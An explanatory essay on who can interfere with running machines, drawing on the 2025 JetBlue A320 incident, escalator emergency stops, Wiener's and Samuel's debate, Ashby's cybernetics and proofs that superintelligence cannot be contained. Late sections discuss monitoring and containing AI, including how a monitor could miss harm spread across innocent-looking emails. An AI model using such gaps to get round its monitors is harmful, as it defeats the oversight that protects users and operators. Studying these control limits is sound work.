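# Governing machines that are not fully understood, and who should be able to interfere with them

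## What does it mean to interfere with a machine that is running?

Interfering with a running machine means changing what it does or stopping it. Many machines now work without a person directing each step. Autopilots hold aircraft on course, software approves or refuses loans, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems write and run computer code. People usually keep some way to interfere with such machines. Engineers, lawyers and psychologists study how to build that ability, how well people use it and who should have it. The subject goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that automation can leave both the builders and the operators of a machine without enough understanding to know when to turn it off.

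### Designer, operator and governor

The designer builds the machine and writes its software or, for AI, trains it. The operator runs or supervises it in use. The governor is a regulator, court, minister or board with authority over a machine that it neither built nor runs. Designers know how the machine works and what they tested, but they are seldom present when it is used in situations they did not test. Operators see those situations, but know the machine mostly through its displays, its manual and their own experience. Governors depend on reports from designers and operators, which they can compare across many places, usually some time after the event.

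An airliner's flight-control software is one example. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the US investigators' records. The pilots knew that the aircraft had pitched down and that people were hurt, which was enough for them to divert to Tampa. Finding the cause took another four weeks and required laboratory work.

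Airbus had the software and a test simulator coupled to real aircraft components, but its engineers still had to rule out one scenario after another, as the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC recounts in *Single Event Upset*. The only scenario left was that a high-energy particle had flipped a bit, a stored 0 or 1, in the computer that moves control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. SIDC objects that there was no solar particle storm on the day of the incident, and thinks a cosmic ray is more likely. The US investigation remains open, and NTSB Reports lists the design of the computer's software as a possible contributing factor. Airbus knew more than anyone else about the system, but it learned of the weakness only after passengers had been hurt, and outsiders still dispute part of its explanation.

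The regulators knew less than Airbus and acted the same day. The EU's aviation regulator issued an emergency order, which it replaced in July 2026 with a fuller one, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). Both were based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus, and the American order, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), was based on the European one. The two regulators therefore halted a fleet relying on the designer's account of its own product. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, by SIDC's figures, and fewer than 100 were still grounded by 1 December.

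### Kinds of intervention

The A320 orders combined four kinds of interference. Correction changes the machine itself, so that it behaves differently from then on. Airlines had to replace one version of the computer, L104, with another, L103+. Restriction limits what a machine may do while it keeps running. EASA let an uncorrected aircraft make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. A halt stops a machine that is in operation. Apart from those flights, no affected aircraft could fly again until its computer had been replaced. Withdrawal from use takes a product away from the people who have it, temporarily or permanently. Once an airline had replaced an L104 computer, it was not allowed to put one back.

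An override is a smaller act that replaces one of the machine's decisions or actions with a person's own while the machine keeps running. A pilot who briefly pushes against the autopilot overrides it. Nobody did so on the JetBlue flight, where the autopilot stayed engaged throughout.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates the smaller acts with a car that parks itself. The driver might pause the car while a group of preschool children passes, or take the wheel for the rest of the manoeuvre because the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree. She could also leave the steering to the car and change one setting so that it turns farther from the tree this time. After each of these changes, the car goes back to parking itself. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for such temporary changes, not for an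 emergency stop, which ends the process. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use it more widely, for anything from correcting a single output to halting a process or retraining a system. The wider sense suits the question of who should be able to interfere, because lasting changes are the most disputed.

Halting a running system also differs from declining to release it. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), recounts two events from June 2026 that show the difference. The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from that model and from a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. In the same weeks OpenAI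 delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Anthropic's customers lost a tool they were already using, perhaps in the middle of a job, while OpenAI's customers kept the models they had. Anyone deciding whether to halt a running system can also draw on a record of what it has done in use, whereas before release there are only test results.

### In the loop and on the loop

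How much a person can do depends partly on when the machine needs them. Someone "in the loop" approves each action before the machine takes it. In one of Herrmann's examples, an AI component in a warehouse generates an order to restock a product, and an employee reviews it and adjusts the quantity or timing before it goes out. Someone "on the loop" watches a machine act by itself and may step in, as pilots do when cruising on autopilot. Usage varies, and Herrmann counts people as in the loop if they can intervene in every decision cycle, whether or not the machine waits for them.

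If the person supervising a machine is inattentive, the machine waits when that person is in the loop but carries on when they are on the loop. The JetBlue nose drop lasted four or five seconds, which leaves a pilot little time to notice, understand and act. Requiring approval for every action avoids that problem, but it slows the machine and defeats much of the purpose of automation. Herrmann cites EU guidelines that accept that intervention in every cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. The AI systems that most concern Perez run continuously, with at most occasional oversight by a person.

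Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight from the work of designers and governors because the latter two mostly work from records, at a slower pace. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient but may never see a pattern across cases. The system's designer, who is not there when a single report is wrong, looks across many cases for a decline in performance and eventually retrains the system. A compliance officer reads patients' reports and can order the retraining.

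### Why a trained AI model is hard to read

Ordinary software consists of instructions that people wrote, but it can still surprise them. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. According to SIDC's summary of the official findings, a faulty sensor unit had sent out spikes of wrong data, and two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could lead the flight-control software to treat the aircraft as stalling and push the nose down. The final report took three years, but the software had a definite procedure for handling the sensor data. Engineers could follow that procedure step by step, and Airbus rewrote it.

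A trained AI model has no such procedure to rewrite. Its designers choose a general structure and a large body of examples, and leave the rest to an automatic process. That process feeds in an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. It repeats this for a vast number of examples. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has billions of these numbers. When someone types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the stored numbers by multiplying and adding through many layers, and turns the result back into words.

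Suppose a bank's old program contains the rule "if income is below 20,000, refuse the loan". An auditor can find that line, ask who wrote it and have it deleted. Now suppose the bank trains a model on its past decisions, and the model refuses the same people. The auditor can print out every number in the model and find no line about income. The refusal results from many multiplications combined, and the numbers involved also contribute to other decisions, so changing them to fix one fault may disrupt behaviour that was fine before. Designers therefore learn much of what a model does by testing it, as an outsider would. They also study the numbers directly, with partial success. Gaube and colleagues list this opacity, along with the element of chance in AI outputs, among the reasons AI is harder to oversee than older automation.

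The difficulty is with the model, but a working AI system has other parts. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request. A conventional program around the model has access to the email account and sends the message. An engineer can close the account or cut the connection without being able to interpret any of the numbers in the model.

### What a successful intervention needs

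An intervention requires a trigger, enough knowledge to choose the right action, the authority to take it, and a means that works. The trigger is evidence or a signal that justifies acting and arrives in time. Perez divides the problem similarly but asks whose knowledge counts in the decision, while the question here is whether the person who must act knows enough.

The emergency stop button beside an escalator seems to let anyone passing interfere with the machine. They can see the danger, need only push the button once, and don't need permission. Al-Sharif's *The Two Modes of Failure of Escalator Braking Systems* describes one public escalator whose steps came to rest about two seconds after the button was pressed.

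Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez recounts from press reports and surveillance video that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked button. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The trigger, the authority and the means were all present. The riders may not have thought of the button, which would be a lack of knowledge. Or they may have known about it and left the matter to someone else, in which case knowledge was present too and all four together were not enough.

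The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, the person directly ahead pressed the stop within about two minutes, and the rider came away with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). In June, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge had pressed the stop for a trapped person, who was unhurt, the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports. These rescues show the value of pressing the stop promptly, but they do not prove that the campaign worked, since a person one step ahead is in a different position from people on a parallel staircase before dawn.

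Any one of the four can be missing while the others are in place. The means is missing when an escalator's brakes are worn or badly adjusted. Pressing the stop button cuts the power to the motor, but on a crowded escalator the passengers' weight then drives the steps downwards faster than before. Al-Sharif reports speeds as high as 2 metres per second, and passengers who pressed the button repeatedly to no effect. The same fault can also leave the staff without a trigger, because when they test the escalator empty after the accident, friction alone stops it and nothing appears to be wrong.

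Riders in Washington lacked the knowledge to stop an escalator because the transit authority, fearing pranksters, did not at first publicise the stop buttons. According to Perez, it ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when their clothing caught in an escalator. Anyone present at an escalator has the authority to stop it, but in other settings that authority is often missing. A US workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger in a plant cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order.

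People do not need to know what is wrong with a machine to stop it. Technical Safety BC's *Escalator noise prompts shopper to hit emergency stop button on mall escalator* (2019) describes a shopper in Victoria, Canada, who heard a noise from an escalator and pressed the stop button. A bolt had come loose and a guide track had dropped into the path of the steps. But people do need some idea of what a stop will do, because a sudden one can throw riders off their feet. For ordinary stops, engineers provide a "glide stop", which slows the steps gradually. Al-Sharif puts the share of unplanned stops that can lead to falls at 2.5 per cent, and recommends a limit on how sharply the steps may slow.

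In May 2026, several passengers fell on a crowded escalator at Thiruvananthapuram Central station in India. Someone had pressed the emergency stop and the escalator halted with a jerk, according to a preliminary assessment reported by the news site ThePrint. Fletcher (2026) reports in *India's Southern Railway Orders Probe After Sudden Escalator Reversal* that the escalator stopped and then moved backwards, which would suggest weak brakes as well as unnecessary use of the emergency stop. Stopping a plant or a network can also cause harm, on a much larger scale.

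One bystander at an escalator can have everything needed to intervene. In the A320 case, the crew and passengers experienced the trigger, Airbus had the knowledge, the regulators had the authority and the airlines' mechanics had the means. It took 29 days to bring these together. Perez finds an even sharper division in agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out tasks through tools and accounts with little human involvement. The developer, the organisation that deploys the system and the company that runs the infrastructure can each stop only part of it.

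## Why might neither the designer nor the operator know enough to intervene?

Airbus had four weeks to work out what had probably gone wrong on the JetBlue flight. Norbert Wiener, who named and largely founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was worried about machines that leave people much less time. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that a machine may do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing.

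### Wiener's argument

Wiener was answering a common reassurance. People told him that nothing could come out of a machine except what its makers had put in, and they concluded that its makers could interfere with it whenever they liked. He granted that people may be able to understand, sooner or later, any machine they can build. But he saw no reason to expect that they would understand it in less time than the machine takes to do its work. His argument has five premises:

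1. Machines carry out some tasks much faster than people can react.
2. Machines that learn find strategies that their makers did not foresee.
3. When a machine works out part of its own program, its designer and its operator both lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its results.
4. People control things by feedback: they see what is happening and adjust. The power to change a machine's course is therefore useless to someone who lacks information about where it is heading.
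5. Some of the things machines do cannot be undone.

Wiener concluded that people may not know when to turn the machine off until it is too late. He mentions irreversibility only near the end, when he warns about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene before it is complete. But his argument depends on irreversibility, because stopping the machine late would be enough if people could undo the damage.

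### The checkers program

Wiener's evidence for unforeseen strategies was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. To choose a move, the program looked ahead through possible moves and replies and scored each position it reached. The score was a sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces or control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight that set its importance. The program picked the move with the best score on the basis that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program.

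Samuel wrote the list of features but left the program to find the weights. After each move, the program compared its first score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the second score was higher, then broadly speaking the program raised the weights of the features that had counted in the position's favour. It used 16 features at a time, in addition to the count of pieces, and replaced those that seemed to matter little with others from a list of 38. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives an example in which the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2.

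*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the standard of the person who had programmed it. Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours. Samuel had not known how to weight the features the program used, or even whether some of them were good or bad for a player. After 13 or 14 games in one series of tests, the program had reversed the signs of many of its initial weights.

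This is good evidence that a designer may not foresee what a learning machine will do. Wiener also took Samuel's defeats as proof, reasoning that a designer who had foreseen all the machine's habits should beat it easily. But a program can beat someone who knows every rule it follows by calculating further ahead than that person can. The defeats were also not very impressive. Wiener acknowledged that Samuel was no expert at checkers and that, after some instruction and practice, he went back to winning. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program became famous for a single win in a publicised match in 1962, and people later exaggerated what it had achieved.

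Samuel could still correct his program. It usually took about 30 seconds to make a move, and it periodically printed the 12 features with the largest weights. When its progress was erratic, he studied the records and found several causes, including bad play by opponents, which often misled it. He could also stop the learning and return the program to an earlier state. He had not foreseen its strategies, but he had enough time and information to intervene, and the program could do nothing worse than lose a game while he decided what to do.

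### Power without information

Wiener compared two medical conditions to explain why a working off switch may be useless. A paralysed patient cannot move, whereas a patient with locomotor ataxia may have working muscles but cannot stand, because they can no longer sense their body's position or whether they are about to fall. Someone in charge of a fast machine may similarly be able to switch it off but lack the information to know when they should.

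Wiener made the point more directly in a chapter he added to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. He had often heard that learning machines bring no new dangers because people can turn them off whenever they like. He replied that to do so effectively, people need "information as to whether the danger point has come", and that building a machine does not guarantee that they will have it. He thought Samuel's losses to the checkers program already implied this. That is a weak example, because Samuel lacked a better move but could see that he was losing and could have ended the game at any time.

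Wiener's other illustrations describe different kinds of ignorance. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water. He sees the water rising and knows he should stop the broom, but he cannot remember the words that stop it. He breaks the broom in two, but both halves go on fetching water. His master comes back just in time. Wiener remarks that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the spell, he might have drowned before he found it.

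The owner of a bottle factory has the opposite problem. He knows how the factory works and how to stop it, but he doesn't know that customers are no longer buying, and studying the machinery wouldn't tell him. Because he has programmed the factory for maximum output, he may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if the machine doesn't learn and isn't especially fast.

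In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress with what they expected. Because the feedback passes through them, they can turn back in time. If designers instead build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, he thought, catastrophe becomes much more likely. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle that let him take over when he saw a tree ahead. A handle would not help the owner of a machine that can't be inspected in the same way, because the owner could not see when to use it.

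### The timing condition

An intervention takes time in three ways. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and wait for the action to take effect. If all of these are measured from the moment the fault begins, an intervention succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the action to work < time until the harm is irreversible.

Suppose a trading program starts buying shares at the wrong price, and the losses will ruin the firm in 60 seconds. An alarm sounds after 10 seconds. The supervisor takes 40 seconds to confirm the alarm is genuine, and cancelling the orders takes another 15. Now suppose the bottle factory will ruin its owner after 180 days of unsold production. He needs 14 days to decide what to do and 7 days to shut the factory down. The table shows the result for the trading program, and for the factory depending on how often the owner counts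 his stock. The figures are invented.

| System | Notice | Decide | Act | Total | Harm irreversible after | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | 10 s | 40 s | 15 s | 65 s | 60 s | No |
| Factory, monthly stock count | up to 30 days | 14 days | 7 days | up to 51 days | 180 days | Yes |
| Factory, yearly stock count | up to 365 days | 14 days | 7 days | up to 386 days | 180 days | Not if the fault begins soon after a count |

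The supervisor in this example has done nothing wrong, and 40 seconds is quick for a decision that could cost the firm a day's business. Telling her to be more alert would gain a few seconds at most. The designer could gain more time by limiting how many shares the program may buy per minute. If the limit halves the rate of loss, the firm has 120 seconds before it is ruined, and she stops the program with 55 seconds to spare. The factory owner only needs to count more often, without changing his machine.

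Operators who don't understand a machine are slower to intervene. They notice faults late if they don't know what normal behaviour looks like, and they hesitate if they can't tell a real fault from a false alarm. In the worst case they never notice the fault, however slowly the machine acts.

### Samuel's reply

In September 1960 *Science*, which had printed Wiener's paper, published a reply by Samuel, who knew the checkers program better than anyone. He thought Wiener was treating machines as if they were magical. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine has no will and that, except for rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and it can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. In Samuel's view,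 anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's experiments support much of this. He gave the program the rules of checkers, the list of features and the instruction that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he reversed the sign of that instruction, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Practice would make it better at losing them but would not correct the goal. The program also could not invent new features, because Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

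The reply works against some of Wiener's claims. In the 1960 paper, he compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who dominates his Roman master. He also thought that more capable machines would bring closer the day when machines rule people, which the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. The comparison works only if machines have aims of their own, as slaves do. Wiener gave no evidence that machines have such aims, and the checkers program clearly had none.

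But the argument about turning machines off doesn't require a machine with a will. The bottle factory has none and still ruins its owner. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that was not put in is about where a result comes from, while Wiener was asking whether anyone can foresee it. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on a calculator has put in everything that determines the product but doesn't know what it will be. Wiener had rejected Samuel's objection in advance in the 1960 paper, and he returned to it in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he agreed that the designer had in one sense built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence but denied that the designer must have foreseen the resulting habits. Samuel's own paper supports Wiener on this point, since it describes weights that Samuel could not have specified beforehand.

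By making an exception for malfunctions, Samuel also leaves out many of the cases when people need to stop a machine. If a particle did flip a bit in the JetBlue aircraft's computer, the computer produced something that nobody had put into it.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he did not change his mind. In comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. By then computers had been in wide use for more than twenty years and had done a great deal of good, which is evidence against anyone who expected early disaster. It is weaker evidence against the claim that people may notice some dangers too late, because computers had mainly been used, as Samuel remarked, to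 store and process information, and clerks can usually correct a wrong record after they discover it.

In the same comments, Samuel approved of Wiener's statement from the early 1950s that the dangers of machines are those of human stupidity and shortcomings in material form. The bottle factory example has a similar lesson, since the mistake there is the owner's. Samuel and Wiener disagreed more about whether people will discover such mistakes in time than about who is at fault.

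### What the conclusion requires

Four of Wiener's premises are empirical, and they are true of some machines and false of others. If the claim that machines outrun human reactions refers to speed in seconds, it is true of an aircraft that pitches down for four or five seconds and false of a bottle factory. The important question is whether harm occurs before people have the information they need to intervene. Wiener made a similar point when he wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

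Samuel's program supports the claim that learning machines find unforeseen strategies, but machines that don't learn can also surprise people. The software on the Qantas A330 did not learn, yet its designers did not foresee how it would respond to two spikes of bad data.

Designers and operators may lose only part of their understanding of a machine. Wiener wrote that they lose it for "many of the stages" of the machine's working, which leaves open whether those include the stages that matter for deciding to stop it. The sorcerer's apprentice understood nothing about the broom and still knew that he had to stop it. How much a person must understand to control a machine is a separate question, which Wiener did not settle.

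Whether a machine's harm can be undone depends on where people use it as well as on how it works. For example, the same faulty program might spoil a practice game or launch a missile.

The premise about feedback is different, because it mostly explains what it means to control something by watching it. A partial exception is that a person who switches a machine off every evening, without any information about danger, will sometimes prevent harm by luck. But Wiener's claim was about turning a machine off effectively, which means at the right time.

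Wiener's conclusion follows only if harm is irreversible and comes faster than people can react, and if the people in charge lack information. If harm comes slowly enough, they can investigate first, as Samuel did with his program.

If the harm is reversible, a late stop is good enough. The "flash crash" of May 2010 reminded the writer Doug Hill of Wiener (*Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*, Technology and Society, 2017). American share averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, and people later blamed computerised trading. Hardly anyone understood the crash while it was happening. But prices regained much of the loss the same afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades, so most of the damage was not permanent.

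People who know exactly what the danger is can decide in advance when a machine must stop and build in a device that stops it, even if the machine acts too fast for a person to intervene. Wiener accepted this for dangers that engineers already understand, and gave the example of a pump that empties itself when it fails instead of exploding under pressure. But he thought such "failsafe" devices were of very little value against a danger that nobody has recognised, because nobody can design a response to it.

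Wiener worried most about learning machines deciding when to launch nuclear weapons, which he thought quite likely to happen one day. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it anything would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. The launch would be quick and final, and nobody would have the experience to recognise the error in time, because no one had ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The designer must then foresee everything that the operator would otherwise have corrected along the way.

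### Later versions of the argument

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, quoted Wiener's warning in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* and thought it had already come true. His examples were large systems that teams of programmers put together over many years, not machines that learn. By the time an organisation relies on such a system, many of the people who wrote it have left, and nobody knows all the rules by which it reaches its decisions. The remaining staff are afraid to change it, because any substantial alteration may bring the system down. Rosenberg's MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), linked this kind of incomprehensibility to the need to trust computer systems.

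In Weizenbaum's account, users don't understand a system because the people who did have left, and speed plays little part. The users of a payroll or tax system may have years to study it and still not understand it. This problem is easier than Wiener's, at least in principle, because an organisation can pay people to document a system or replace it piece by piece, but it cannot make its staff react in a thousandth of a second.

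The political theorist Langdon Winner widened the argument from single machines to technology as a whole in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), which quotes Wiener at length. Samuel's objection does not apply to Winner, who did not claim that machines have a will. According to Technology and Society, Winner held that people cannot master their technologies because everything is connected with everything else, and the effects of any action spread further than anyone can predict. He also described how societies come to depend on technologies so heavily that they cannot give them up. People may then know that a system is doing harm and still keep it running because they cannot do without it.

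## How much understanding does control require?

Wiener left open how much people need to understand a machine to control it. Four years before Wiener's paper, the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had published a way to calculate part of the answer.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby's 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treats control as a contest between disturbances, which push a system away from where someone wants it, and a regulator, which responds to them. The regulator can be a person or a device. "Variety" is the number of different possibilities on each side, and Ashby often measured it in bits. One bit is a choice between two possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number, so 8 possibilities amount to 3 bits. His law of requisite variety sets a minimum, in bits:

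variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Suppose the weather makes a storeroom 0 to 7 degrees too warm, in whole degrees, with all eight cases equally likely. The owner has a cooler that is either off or on, and it lowers the temperature by 4 degrees when on. The table shows how far the room ends up from the right temperature, with the owner's best choice in bold. The figures are invented.

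| Weather makes the room too warm by | Cooler off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −4 |
| 1 | **1** | −3 |
| 2 | **2** | −2 |
| 3 | **3** | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | **0** |
| 5 | 5 | **1** |
| 6 | 6 | **2** |
| 7 | 7 | **3** |

The disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the responses have 1, so at least 2 bits, or four outcomes, must remain. The owner gets exactly four: 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm. No policy could leave fewer, because one of the two settings has to deal with at least four kinds of weather. No number appears twice in the same column, so that setting alone produces at least four temperatures. An owner who wants the same temperature in all weather needs eight settings.

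An owner with eight settings but no thermometer has to guess, and will be right one time in eight. Francis Heylighen's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* makes the general point that a blind choice is less likely to work when there are more kinds of disturbance. In a more exact version of Ashby's law, the amount to subtract is the information that the responses carry about the disturbances. An owner who guesses subtracts 0 bits, so the temperature varies at least as much as the weather does. An owner who matches every setting to the thermometer subtracts 3 bits, and the variation can then disappear. Similarly, Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia has plenty of possible movements but no information to choose between them.

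The law measures a fairly limited kind of understanding. The owner has to tell apart the conditions that need different responses, but he doesn't have to know why the room is warm or how the cooler works.

Everything above assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes. This is true of the cooler, which lowers any temperature by 4 degrees. But some things absorb disturbances without any response from the regulator, and Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, subtract a further term for this "buffering". If thick walls made neighbouring kinds of weather feel the same indoors, they would remove 1 bit, and a two-setting cooler of the right strength could hold the room to two temperatures. Heylighen and Joslyn's example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, but still finds food and avoids poisons in surroundings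 that vary in far more than two ways.

### When a halt can replace understanding

Ashby's assumption can fail completely when the response is to halt the machine. An escalator might have any of eight dangerous faults, such as a loose bolt, a caught shirt or a trapped shoe. If the stop button brings the steps gently to rest in every case, one response turns all eight conditions into the same outcome. Under Ashby's assumption, a single response would have left eight different outcomes. The shopper in Victoria who heard a noise only had to decide whether to press the button, and where an unnecessary stop does little harm, frequent false alarms are acceptable.

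A stop button lets someone control a machine they don't understand only if the machine has a safe state and stopping it reaches that state from every condition. Al-Sharif's escalators with worn brakes don't meet this requirement, because the button stops an empty escalator but not a crowded one. Since the same response can lead to different outcomes, Ashby's law applies, and the person at the button needs to know about the load and the brakes before pressing it.

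The A320 orders show both situations. Regulators could ground the fleet before anyone had settled why the JetBlue aircraft's nose dropped, because a parked aircraft cannot pitch down in flight, whatever is wrong with its computers. The crew at 35,000 feet had no equally safe option and needed to know how to keep flying the aircraft until they reached Tampa.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

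In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The paper set out to prove a much stronger requirement, that anyone who controls a system successfully must have a model of it. Its theorem is much weaker than its title, which people still quote as an established result.

In the theorem, the outcome depends on the state of the system and on the regulator's response. The regulator may choose at random, so Conant and Ashby describe it by how likely it is to give each response in each state. They call a regulator optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

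To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives response A and sometimes response B in the same state, and these lead to different outcomes. It could make outcomes more predictable by more often choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so it was not optimal. A and B must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can drop one of them without changing the outcome. Repeating this step for every state leaves a fixed rule with one response per state.

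Conant and Ashby call any regulator that follows such a rule a model, because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping". This is a very weak sense of "model". A storeroom owner who switches the cooler on at 4 degrees or more fits it, even if he knows nothing about weather. So does a device that always gives the same response, since that is also a fixed rule.

Even in this thin sense, the title's "every" is wrong, because some optimal regulators are not models. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this, but call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". For example, an owner who tosses a coin to choose between two identical coolers does no worse than one who always uses the same cooler. Their measure of success also doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the outcome, so a faulty cooler that kept food at exactly 40 degrees in all weather would count as a perfect regulator. And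 in the theorem, the regulator can respond to the complete state of the system, whereas operators see only what is on their displays.

Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that regulating a system requires a model of it, and many people have agreed. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires an internal model, but denies that the theorem proves anything about machine consciousness. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds the theorem of little immediate use for AI because its premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

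In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repair the theorem by changing what "model" means. They call a regulator good if, given a suitable start, it can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states indefinitely, as a thermostat does when it holds a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them correctly as its sensors react. The observer finds the belief for each internal state by listing the outside conditions that can occur with that state while regulation is working. If the heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, the observer can treat "heater on" as the belief that the room is in that range.

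This theorem covers all good regulators, but some of their models are trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs about a crime change with every clue and determine what she does next. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice to start every design by building a model. Someone with a stop button and a reliable safe state needs a model little more complex than the doorstop's, while a pilot landing a damaged aircraft needs one much closer to the detective's.

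### Can anyone check a program in advance?

Designers would depend less on operators if they could check before release that a program will never do harm. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property that depends only on a program's results and that some programs have and others lack. For example, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether there is an input for which its answer is 7.

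*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (posted in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021), applies this kind of reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would do harm. To find out whether a program T finishes on some input, you could write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T finishes, so the checker's verdict would show whether T finishes. Turing had proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that no procedure can contain every superintelligent program either, because they think containing one requires first deciding whether it would do harm.

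The proof is correct, but it concerns a procedure that has to judge every possible program. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people will be unable to contain powerful AI, acknowledges in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Nobody has to run arbitrary programs, so a checker can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell", and its users can refuse everything in the last group. They will lose the use of some harmless programs, but that isn't dangerous.

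Designers can also write programs that are easy to check. Suppose a bank sets loan sizes with a trained model that nobody can interpret. The bank passes every loan through a final step that reduces any amount above 20,000 to 20,000. An auditor can then prove, without examining the model, that the system never lends more than 20,000 at a time. Engineers have proved far more about ordinary software. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires.

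Such proofs need an exact statement of what the program must never do, such as "never lend more than 20,000". "Never harm anyone" is not exact enough. The bank's final step also does not help a customer whom the model wrongly refuses.

People can also monitor a program as it runs. No procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will finish, but anyone can stop one that has been running for an hour. The conventional program that sends an AI model's emails can hold back any message to an unapproved address without predicting which messages the model will produce. Alfonseca and colleagues mostly rule out this kind of monitoring because they require a verdict from a simulation before the real program acts. But the monitor still has to recognise harm in time, and a hundred emails that each look innocent might together reveal a trade secret.

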